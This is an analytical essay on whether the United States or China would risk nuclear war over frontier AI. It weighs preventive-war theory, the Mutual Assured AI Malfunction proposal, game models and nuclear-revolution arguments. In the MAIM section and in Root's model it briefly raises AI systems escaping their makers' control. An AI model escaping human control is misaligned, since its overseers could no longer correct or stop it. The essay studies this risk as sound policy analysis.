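# Whether States Would Risk Nuclear War over Frontier AI

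## Nuclear deterrence and the AI race in brief

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and each has enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other's cities. International security analysts disagree about whether this competition could bring the two countries close to nuclear war. One question is how much risk of nuclear war a country's leaders would accept to stop a nuclear-armed rival if they learned that it was months away from an AI system powerful enough to settle the contest between them, or that it was about to destroy their own effort to build such a system.

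Nobody knows whether any AI system could give a country a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on every rival, including nuclear-armed ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all of them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how superintelligence might follow quickly on AGI if AI systems took over AI research and produced better systems that did the research even faster. A country that went through this cycle alone might gain a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, are more skeptical. They assume for the sake of argument that AGI arrives, but they don't expect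 it to make the country that has it dominant automatically. Its government would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons or influence without excessive sacrifice, and would sometimes fail. Leaders in a crisis would have to decide before anyone knew which account was right.

### The vocabulary of deterrence

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by threatening harm that would outweigh the gain. The usual explanation for why neither superpower attacked the other's homeland during the Cold War is that each expected nuclear retaliation. A threat deters only if the opponent believes it, which is the main difficulty with nuclear threats. An enemy will readily believe that a country would fire back after its cities were destroyed. It has less reason to believe that the same country would start a nuclear exchange over something smaller, because retaliation would then ruin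 that country. Strategists therefore ask which interests are vital, meaning that a state considers them worth a major war and, in nuclear strategy, some risk of nuclear war.

A secure second strike is the ability to retaliate with devastating nuclear force after any attack. Submarines are the standard example, because an attacker who destroyed every American missile silo and air base would still face the missiles aboard submarines it had failed to find. A disarming first strike is an attack that destroys or disables an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. No state has ever attempted one against a nuclear-armed rival, but fear of one has shaped how states build their arsenals.

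Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, uses Chinese-language sources to show that Chinese leaders long thought a small nuclear force was enough. Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. In the 1980s, once China could strike back at Soviet cities, it stopped expanding that force. After 2011 its leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary and worried that American weapons might destroy most of China's missiles on the ground and missile defenses might intercept the rest.

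As a hypothetical example, if a surprise attack destroyed 95 percent of the roughly 290 warheads China had in 2019, and defenses stopped 80 percent of the rest, about three would get through. With 600 warheads, six would get through. Three might be enough by Mao's standard, but a slightly more effective attack would reduce that to one or none. Most of the 2019 warheads were also on missiles that could not reach the continental United States.

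The nuclear threshold is the point in a conflict at which a state would use nuclear weapons. Outsiders can only guess where a state's threshold lies, and its leaders may not know themselves until they face the choice in a crisis. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's summary of its yearly arms survey. Both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. Indian planners could have expected the attacks to stay below Pakistan's threshold, as they did, but could not have known this beforehand.

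Strategists also distinguish preventive attacks, which aim to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, from pre-emptive attacks, which respond to an attack thought to be imminent. The textbook case of pre-emption is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed near the border, although historians still argue about how imminent the danger was. The American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities were preventive. Perry World House (2026), a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, judges that they have not so far achieved their purpose. An attack on an AI program would normally be preventive too, since the attacker would fear what the rival could do once the system was finished. Unlike Iran, however, the United States and China could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

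### Three arsenals and no treaty

The most widely used public count is in *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm institute's yearbook. Its estimates for January 2026 are as follows.

| Country | Deployed warheads | Stored warheads | Usable stockpile | Total, including retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
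| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | 620 |

All of these figures are approximate. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives about 600 for China, which matches the figure above within the margin of error for such estimates.

China's nuclear arsenal is growing faster than any other country's. It has more than doubled since 2019, and the US Defense Department projects that it will have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. SIPRI notes that even then, China would have only about a quarter of the current American or Russian stockpile. Its launchers have increased more sharply. Since 2020 China has built about 320 silos for long-range missiles in three desert fields, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that it already has more land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. China keeps most of its warheads in storage,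 away from the missiles.

Two other changes affect whether China could retaliate after a surprise attack, one in its submarine-launched missiles and the other in its early-warning system. On July 6, 2026, a Chinese submarine fired a missile more than 7,200 kilometers into the Pacific. That type can reach Alaska and Hawaii from waters near China but not the continental United States, and the Pentagon believes a longer-range missile has already replaced it on patrol. China is also building a system to detect incoming missiles. The Pentagon reports that Chinese satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command center within three or four minutes, which would probably let China fire before the incoming warheads landed. Such a system makes a disarming strike harder, but it also leaves leaders only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real.

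American officials and analysts disagree about the purpose of China's nuclear buildup. Some think China wants parity with the United States or is preparing to use nuclear threats to coerce its neighbors, while Zhang argues that its main motive is fear that its nuclear force would not survive an attack. Zhang's explanation fits better with China's emphasis on silos, submarines and early warning, and with a stockpile that remains far below parity. Under either explanation, an American president has less reason each year to hope that a first strike would leave China unable to retaliate.

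New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired on February 5, 2026. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in 2010, and it held the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. (The treaty counted a heavy bomber as one warhead however many it could carry, which is one reason the deployed totals in the table are higher.) FAS's *The Aftermath* (2026) recounts that Russia had offered to observe the central limits for one more year, though without verification. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the US government let the deadline pass without replying and said it wanted a new and better agreement. Russia has since said it will stay within the limits for the near term.

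China was never a party to New START. On November 19, 2026, Presidents Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration contains no limits on weapons, and no arms control negotiations are under way, as the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) complains. Part of the practical loss is information, because the United States and Russia no longer make the treaty declarations that gave people outside government data to check.

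### Who leads in AI, and by how much

American companies lead the AI race. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests of AI models into one index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. In its data, which run to about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier.

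Other measures give a smaller gap. Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the best open-weight models have been only four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. In October, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily reported a performance gap of about 3 percent, the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). That figure is compatible with a lag of several months, because scores bunch together near the top of a test and gaining a few points there can take half a year.

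The trend is uncertain too. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months as American export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models took effect. The gap also looks wider in some fields. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the new Chinese model well below the most recent frontier models at cyber tasks, an ability with obvious military uses. Four to nine months is a reasonable estimate of the gap for December 2026, but it covers only released models, and neither government can be sure what the other country's laboratories are holding back.

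How much a seven-month lead matters depends on how quickly AI will improve, which is disputed. If it improves at a steady pace, a government that has fallen behind can catch up and has little reason to panic. If AI systems begin to improve themselves in a rapid cycle, a country seven months ahead could have superintelligence while its rival does not.

A country's frontier AI program consists of the companies, staff, chips, data centers, power supply and models it uses to build its most capable AI. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading companies in the United States and dozens of strong developers in China. Both countries' programs depend on very large data centers, because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialized chips in close and constant communication. These data centers need as much electricity as a city, along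 with their own substations and cooling plant. They take a long time to build, and commercial satellites can photograph the construction from the first earthworks.

A rival can see where an AI program is, but it has much more trouble seeing how far the program has got, because models and methods are information, which nobody can count from orbit and which staff can copy to another place. Rendall and colleagues therefore expect governments to reach different conclusions about the balance of power. Data centers are also too large to hide or move as submarines do, so an AI program has no equivalent of a secure second-strike force. Air defenses, backup sites and, above all, its government's threats against an attacker protect it instead.

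### Striking a program and answering a strike

Discussions of whether states would risk nuclear war over AI usually conflate two decisions that different governments would make: whether to strike a rival's AI program, and how to respond to a strike on one's own.

A government that attacks a rival's AI program might use sabotage or conventional missiles, with no need or desire to use nuclear weapons. It would risk nuclear retaliation in the hope of delaying the program. If the attack destroyed the rival's data centers, nuclear retaliation would not restore them and would probably lead to nuclear strikes on the rival's own cities. It might deter further attacks, but so might a conventional strike on the attacker's data centers or forces.

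Leaders could easily be willing to bomb a rival's data centers but not to use nuclear weapons over the loss of their own. These two kinds of willingness also have opposite effects on the risk of war. The readier a government is to strike, the more likely war becomes. But a government that would certainly answer a strike with nuclear weapons might never be struck, if its rival knew this. Someone who says only that states "would risk nuclear war over AI" could mean either kind of willingness.

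Evidence about whether a state would strike a rival's AI program is weak evidence about how the rival would respond, and vice versa. The attacks on Iran show that governments will strike a technology program they fear, at least when the target has no nuclear weapons. The fighting between India and Pakistan is more relevant to how a state would respond, because India attacked bases that probably mattered to Pakistan's nuclear forces and Pakistan replied with conventional weapons. Policy work has so far paid more attention to striking. CNAS recommends that the US government run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, but it does not recommend one on how to answer an attack on American data centers. The two decisions are still connected, because a government considering a strike has to guess how its rival would respond.

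Analysts have offered three main views of what governments would do. The first is that leaders who believe the winner of the AI race takes everything will see defeat as a threat to national survival and will run nuclear risks to avoid it. The second, based on the theory of the nuclear revolution, is that a state able to retaliate after any attack is safe from conquest whatever its rival builds, and so can tolerate falling behind. The third is that the outcome depends on what leaders believe about AI, and that they are unlikely to hold the beliefs that would lead them to war.

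## The case that states would risk nuclear war rather than lose the race

States sometimes start wars because they expect to be weaker later. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as an attempt to hold back a rival. Analysts who expect leaders to risk nuclear war over AI build on this idea. They think losing the AI race would also be a decline, perhaps a steeper one than any great power has faced.

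### Why a declining state might fight

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that agree on how a war would probably end should both prefer to settle on similar terms without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A rising state would like to promise that it won't exploit its strength later, and the declining state would like to accept, but nobody can enforce the promise. Both know that the rising state will have good reason to break it.

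In Fearon's model, two states divide something worth 1 in each period, over and over. State A is rising. It would win a war now with probability p₁, and from the next period on with a higher probability p₂. State B is declining, and war would cost it c. Both give the next period a weight δ, slightly below 1, compared with the present one. Once A is stronger, it will demand as much as B will concede without fighting. The most that A can do to keep the peace today is to let B have everything for one period. B still does better by attacking when

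δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

which means, roughly, when its expected fall in power is large compared with the cost of war.

Suppose A's chance of winning is about to jump from 30 to 80 percent, with δ = 0.9 and c = 1. Holding the whole prize forever would be worth 10 to B, so attacking now is worth 7 minus the cost of 1, or 6. B attacks because peace is worth at most 1.9, which is the value of getting everything for one period and a tenth of it afterwards. If war is so costly that A can later demand everything, the formula no longer applies. Peace is then worth 1 to B and war is worth 7 − c, so at any cost above 6, B keeps the peace even though it loses the whole prize from the next period on.

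In preventive-war theory, nuclear weapons affect a state's decision to fight by making war more destructive. The theory predicts that a nuclear-armed state will still fight to stop its own decline if the decline is steep enough and its leaders think they can probably keep the war limited.

In this model, a declining state fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack or think its rival malicious. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders watched Russia's army grow. Even if Russia never attacked, it could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and Germany could not have relied on a Russian promise not to. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, and he cites Jack Levy's finding that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause war. But he thinks it made Germany's leaders much more willing to risk one.

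The size and speed of a shift in power matter most. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that large, rapid shifts explain preventive wars, attacks by states that would gain from striking first, and fights over territory that itself confers power. A declining state can use force to lock in good terms while it is still strong, so the rising state must promise it at least what it could get by fighting. Powell argues that if the shift is large and fast enough, the rising state will certainly want to break that promise. An AI program resembles strategic territory because a state that agreed to stop its own would give up strength it might need to enforce the agreement.

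Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that the rising state in such models wants peace, because it gains by waiting. The danger comes from the state that expects to fall behind, which may still be the stronger of the two. Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) traces major wars to dominant powers that feared a deep decline. In an AI race, the state that expects to fall behind could be an American government that saw its lead vanishing or a Chinese government that could not close the gap.

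### Losing the AI race as a sudden decline

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply this reasoning to Americans who want to race for superintelligence. They grant the racers the assumptions that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put survival first. They then ask how China or Russia would view the project.

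Superintelligence would be decisive, they argue, only if it arrived as a sudden leap, because rivals could match gradual gains, and only if it removed a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. Any project that could plausibly do both threatens the survival of every nuclear-armed adversary its owner has. American advocates have given those adversaries more reason to worry. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written of democracies using AI to turn military superiority into an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

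An all-out nuclear attack on the United States would be suicidal, so it would be no better for China than losing the race. Katzke and Futerman think a limited attack might look better. China could use cyberweapons, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons against the US program, and hope that the United States, which also wants to avoid nuclear war, would not retaliate with full force. China might prefer an uncertain risk of escalation to permanent insecurity. Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions: a rival that doesn't grasp what superintelligence means, one that doesn't know about the project, and one that thinks it can win the race itself.

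In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Schmidt and AI data company founder Wang similarly predict that states would sabotage any bid for sole dominance before it succeeded. They fear that superintelligence could give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power, with weapons that undo nuclear deterrence, or at least dominance in everything short of nuclear war. They also think a rival's project would be dangerous if it failed, because an AI that escaped its makers' control would threaten everyone. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and regard it as the default, since AI programs are hard to protect. The sabotage could escalate from spying and covert interference to open attack.

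MAIM is meant to prevent nuclear war, and *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for governments to agree on rules for the escalation ladder. But the threat of sabotage deters only if some state is willing to escalate. The paper cites the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" as a sign that people have ranked subjugation below death before, and it mentions American interest in the 1960s in attacking China's nuclear program.

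*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, divides the argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) into three steps: China expects an American superintelligence to disempower it, China therefore acts against the American program, and the United States backs down rather than risk a third world war. The last step is easy to overlook, but the outcome depends on it. MAIM keeps the peace if one government is willing to risk nuclear war and the other is not, but the same reasoning leads to war if both are willing.

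Countries far behind in AI may be the most dangerous. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) suggest that a state with a weak program, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war once it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. This fits Katzke and Futerman's exception for states that think they can win. China has a strong AI program and some reason to wait, whereas Russia has a larger nuclear arsenal but no comparable AI program.

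Rendall and colleagues are more hesitant. They think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. They are unsure whether cyberattacks would stop a program, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They still conclude that either country might risk nuclear war rather than let the other gain a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the other's AI systems were plainly improving themselves in a runaway cycle. They also expect an AI race to make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

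Proponents of this view cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a precedent, and it partly supports them. Soviet missiles in Cuba would not have disarmed the United States, yet President John F. Kennedy accepted a serious risk of war to remove them. But those missiles were nuclear weapons, and Kennedy had photographs to show the world. He also chose a blockade over the air strike that some of his advisers wanted. A president who wanted to act against a data center would find it harder to justify this publicly and would have no close equivalent to a blockade as a first step.

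### What the game models add

David Tan, a finance scholar, has built a model in which governments rush toward disaster knowingly. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, considers two states that must each decide when to deploy AGI. V is the value of winning and I the cost of deploying. The system is safe with probability π. If it isn't, it does damage D to both states. The loser keeps a share S of the prize. The expected payoffs are

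Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

In this model, a state deploys once leading has a higher expected payoff than following. The expected damage is the same whether it leads or follows, so that term drops out and the condition becomes V > I / ((1 − 2S)π), where V is the prize. If S = 0, π = 0.5, I = 10 and the damage D = 100, each state rushes to deploy once the prize exceeds 20, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 120. Tan calls the gap between these thresholds the "suicide region". Doubling the damage to 200 raises the upper threshold to 220 but leaves the lower one at 20, so the prospect of a worse disaster doesn't deter states from rushing.

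The result depends heavily on S, the second mover's share, which Tan sets near zero on the assumption that the second mover loses everything. If the second mover kept 40 percent, neither state would rush until the prize reached 100. At 50 percent, neither would have an incentive to be first.

Tan's model is about deploying unsafe AI and doesn't carry over to nuclear strikes. The damage from an accident cancels out of the decision to deploy because a state that waits suffers the accident anyway. A state that refrains from bombing a nuclear-armed rival avoids the retaliation, so the damage from nuclear war stays in its calculation. Tan makes this contrast himself with a nuclear version of the model, in which the threshold for a first strike rises with the damage. His shorter article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, is less careful and treats mutual assured destruction as no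 longer a deterrent. The model is a good reason to expect reckless racing but a much weaker reason to expect an attack.

Philip Root of RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, models sabotage between the United States and China in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). The model starts as a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whether or not the other sabotages it, so both do. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might come with AGI, repeated rounds, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the competition less stable.

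Repetition usually helps cooperation because players can punish a cheat in the next round. Fearon described an exception in which two gunslingers would each like to shoot the other in the back, and the one who is killed can't retaliate. If losing the AI race were equally final, the prospect of future dealings wouldn't restrain anyone.

In Root's last version, both countries also face shared dangers such as misuse, spread of the technology and loss of control, which can make cooperation worthwhile. Tan gets the opposite result. Timing may explain part of the difference. In a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), a large enough shared risk makes restraint stable, but Tan notes that their model covers governments that have not yet begun to race, while the states in Tan's model are already racing.

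### A worked decision

A simple inequality puts the main terms of the argument together. A government strikes a rival's AI program when

s × d × L > e × N + c

where s is the chance that the strike works and d the chance, as leaders see it, that falling behind would be decisive. L is the loss if it is. On the other side, e is the chance of nuclear war that the strike adds, N the cost of such a war, and c all other costs.

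Let s = 0.4, d = 0.5, L = 60, N = 100 and c = 2. The left side is then 12, so leaders would accept the strike as long as 100e + 2 is below 12, meaning the chance of nuclear war is below 10 percent. If they instead think there is only a 5 percent chance that falling behind would be decisive (d = 0.05), the left side drops to 1.2. That is less than the other costs alone, so they would not strike even if there were no risk of nuclear war.

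| Leaders' beliefs | s | d | L | Highest nuclear risk they accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.4 | 0.5 | 60 | 10% |
| Falling behind is probably not decisive | 0.4 | 0.05 | 60 | They never strike |
| The strike will probably fail | 0.1 | 0.5 | 60 | 1% |
| The country could recover from defeat | 0.4 | 0.5 | 15 | 1% |
| Defeat would be as bad as nuclear war | 0.4 | 0.5 | 100 | 18% |

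The numbers are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones. But they show that a leader can accept a frightening risk without preferring death to defeat, since defeat in the starting case is only 60 percent as bad as nuclear war. The three beliefs on the left side are multiplied together, so the willingness to take the risk disappears quickly when any one of them weakens.

The inequality compares striking only with doing nothing, but a government could also speed up its own program, steal its rival's models or negotiate. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI sector more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. A leader with options like these should count in L only the loss that would remain after using them. The rival could also act to prevent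 a strike. Fearon observes that a rising state may limit its own growing power to avoid an attack, as European powers once did by letting others share in their territorial gains.

The calculation also leaves out time. A strike that delays a program by a year postpones the loss, and the attacker may have to strike again. Two strikes that each carry a 10 percent chance of nuclear war carry a 19 percent chance together. The value of e also depends on how the rival chooses to respond. A bigger attack would probably raise both the chance of success and the chance of escalation. A leader convinced that war was coming anyway would put e near zero and might strike on weak evidence.

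### How final defeat would be

This case depends on defeat in the race being close to irreversible. Fearon's theory of preventive war supports the case, but in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that the theory doesn't apply to AI because nuclear deterrents would survive. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of MAIM, add that the American and Chinese programs are probably only months apart, and such a small lead is a weak basis for world domination.

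Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of months could be enough if AI systems took over AI research entirely, a step they call an intelligence recursion. Leading AI companies plan to automate research this way, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no state can base its security on the hope that the companies are wrong. Promises of peaceful use would not help, since the commitment problem means Russia would not believe them.

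These are good reasons for a government to take the danger seriously, but they don't show that it is likely. With the starting numbers, d must exceed about 8 percent before a strike has any appeal, and it must reach about 29 percent before leaders would accept a 5 percent chance of nuclear war. Being unable to rule out the danger isn't enough to justify values that high.

### What a strike could achieve

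Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that an attack would work. In Geopolitics of AGI's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks a state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could block it. If Mazarr is right, the attacker must choose between a conventional strike with a low s and a nuclear one with a very high e.

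Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI programs are much more fragile. They cite exposed data centers, lax security at the companies, and chip supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. Protecting all of this would slow the program down. Their argument better supports delaying a program than stopping it for good, which is what a state that feared permanent defeat would want. A rival could rebuild its data centers and might still have copies of its models.

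*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises a different objection, which is that the threat of sabotage may not deter. A state that gives up its program loses about as much as it would if a rival attacked it, so it may as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful without deterring everyone. Small attacks would signal that larger ones might follow, and a rival that spent heavily on protection would have less to spend on research. A rival that continued regardless would have revealed its intentions, and others could then justify stronger measures. This last point makes MAIM sound more dangerous, because it describes two nuclear powers both escalating.

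### Recognizing the moment

A government that plans to strike just before its rival wins has to know when its rival is about to win. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), thinks it probably wouldn't know. Counting chips and data centers would miss advances in algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors' models. Research also goes on at many sites, and a rival could spread false information about its progress. Spying to find out more might look like an attempt to steal the technology.

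Arnold describes two errors American officials could make. They might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing project, mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence, and attack. Or they might miss a real breakthrough. Fear of missing a breakthrough makes a mistaken attack more likely, particularly if each side suspects that the other is about to act on the same fear.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead to early or mistaken attacks, but they blame the race rather than MAIM. They are partly right. Arnold's criticism is a strong objection to MAIM as a policy for keeping the peace, but a much weaker one to the prediction that frightened governments would run nuclear risks, and it may even support that prediction.

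Rendall and colleagues also propose a line to watch for, the point at which large numbers of AI systems design their successors without human involvement. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tested where the limit lies. But automated AI research is harder to detect than a cyberattack that blacks out a country, because it happens inside a company's computers and may arrive gradually. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already be visible in the work that AI coding agents do for AI engineers.

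David Abecassis, another critic, warns that a recursion could take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. That would leave a rival time to attack, but it might also leave time to catch up, since a rival four to nine months behind could begin its own recursion before the leader had finished. A strike would make sense only if the recursion were fast enough to make the lead permanent but slow enough for a foreign government to detect it, decide and act.

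## The case that secure nuclear forces make falling behind tolerable

The argument for striking a rival's AI program depends on what the winner of an AI race could do to a loser that still had its nuclear weapons. The theory of the nuclear revolution, which American scholars developed during the Cold War, implies that the winner could do little. It holds that once two states can each retaliate after any attack, neither can conquer the other, and it matters much less which is richer or better armed.

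### Hurting an enemy without defeating its army

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of a 1966 book, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that the number of people nuclear weapons could kill was not what made them new. Japan was defenseless by August 1945, and he thought the United States could probably have exterminated the Japanese population with ordinary bombs, blockade and disease, given enough time and persistence.

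Nuclear weapons changed the order of events in war as well as the speed. In earlier wars, an army usually had to beat the opposing army before it could do anything decisive to the people behind it. In the First World War, the Germans could not reach most French civilians until they broke the Allied lines. Hitler's V-2 rockets flew past the Allied armies and hit British cities, but their explosives were too weak to decide the war. A nuclear missile also flies past the army, and one warhead can destroy a city. A country can therefore lose every battle and still ruin the country that beat it.

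Many of the military advantages people expect from AI, such as better drones and faster planning, would help a country win battles, but by Schelling's reasoning, winning battles would not protect its cities from nuclear attack.

Schelling argued that this theory applies only to states whose nuclear forces would survive an attack. States without such forces are like two gunfighters in a Western. Each can kill the other, but only the slower one dies, because he never gets to shoot back. If a surprise attack could destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons, both sides would be tempted to strike first.

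### Why relative power matters less

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the theory its best-known statement in 1989. It requires that neither side can launch a first strike successful enough to prevent retaliation, according to his definition, which Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) quote in *Roundtable XXIII-11*, a published debate among six scholars. They also quote his remark that mutual assured destruction "is a fact, not a policy", meaning that two governments in this position are vulnerable whether they accept it or not.

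In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Kenneth Waltz (1981) argued that newer weapons matter less once states have secure nuclear forces. When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, its guns made older battleships obsolete because battleships fight each other. Since missiles don't fight other missiles, an old one can destroy a city just as well after the enemy has built a better one. The old missile still has to survive an attack, but Waltz considered that a much simpler problem. He made an exception for a breakthrough in missile defense.

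The exact balance of forces also matters less. Before a conventional war, leaders have to guess who would win, and they are often too optimistic. Japan's leaders attacked the United States in 1941 although they could win only if a series of unlikely events all went their way. A leader who faces nuclear retaliation has the easier task of estimating roughly how many cities the country would lose. Waltz thought that once leaders were asking whether they would lose two cities or ten, they would stop calculating the risks of war and look for a way to avoid it. Even a large error in the estimate would not change that decision. Waltz (1990), in *Nuclear myths and political realities*, called the result security at reasonable cost.

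In *Just Like Yesterday?*, a review of the theory and its recent critics, Avey (2023) describes the theory's implications. States don't need to race for superior weapons, because superiority doesn't bring victory. Allies and strategic territory lose much of their military value. In a dispute, the state defending what it already has usually cares more about the outcome, so challengers should learn to leave it alone. States can also tolerate a rival's faster growth, because the rival can't turn it into conquest.

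This last implication removes the usual motive for preventive war. In Fearon's 1995 model, a state starts a preventive war because it expects a sudden jump in its rival's chance of victory. If neither state can win a war, that jump never comes, and a decline in wealth or technology isn't a reason to fight.

The theory treats even small wars between nuclear powers as dangerous. Jervis and Charles Glaser, another of its main proponents, thought that a limited war could turn nuclear without either government intending it, for example if an officer misread an order or a radar gave a false alarm. Fear of losing control in this way is supposed to keep nuclear powers from fighting at all, and it would apply to a conventional missile attack on a data center as much as to a border war.

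### Wrestling matches and auctions

James Fearon applied the theory to AGI in his 2025 chapter of the Perry World House volume, using the term broadly enough to cover superintelligence. To undo the nuclear revolution, he writes, AI would have to let its owner either destroy a rival's nuclear forces in one attack or stop nearly every weapon the rival launched in retaliation. Fearon thinks both are unlikely, mainly because thousands of things would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, against a rival that could keep changing its forces.

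He also objects to arguments that assume AI could do anything the laws of physics allow. He compares them to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go, because someone can always imagine a threat that can't be countered. He adds that anyone who really expected AI to bring such powers should not want to race for them, since nobody could trust even their own government with them.

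Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the prize. If cities remain vulnerable, an intense crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, or even by using a few nuclear weapons, until one of them gives up. A country whose army has lost can still bid because it still has its missiles. The outcome therefore depends at least as much on how strongly each side cares about the prize as on its conventional forces.

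Suppose that Chinese drones run by a superior AI sank the American Pacific fleet, and China then demanded Hawaii. The United States would have lost the conventional fight, but it could still threaten nuclear escalation, and China would have good reason to think that Americans cared more about Hawaii than it did. If China demanded only that American ships stay away from a disputed reef, a nuclear threat would be much harder to believe. A state with an AI lead could therefore win many smaller disputes without endangering its rival's survival.

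Fearon's main example is North Korea. It has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 percent of America's and 2 percent of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Before nuclear weapons, a state like this would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Fearon judges that North Korea's nuclear forces now make it quite secure against invasion. Even with thousands more warheads and a vastly larger economy, the United States hasn't been able to make North Korea stop building nuclear weapons.

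North Korea is a useful but imperfect example, because nobody invaded it in the half century between the Korean War and its first nuclear test in 2006 either. Fearon notes that even conventional missiles could do terrible damage to Seoul, which is close to the border, and China has a defense treaty with the North. North Korea's survival is evidence that a weak nuclear state can avoid conquest, but it is also poor and isolated, and few American or Chinese leaders would call its position tolerable for their own country.

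### Why new weapons and growth don't bring control

Fearon expects AI to improve weapons, perhaps greatly. But even if an AI system found a brilliant way to use swarms of drones, people would still have to build the factories, train the units and settle the disputes between organizations that any large change causes. Rivals could use that time to adapt. Once ready, the weapons would help their owner take territory from states without nuclear weapons, as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Against a nuclear power, they might win marginal territory that the defender would not risk nuclear war to keep.

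Fearon also guesses that better surveillance and targeting would favor defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground.

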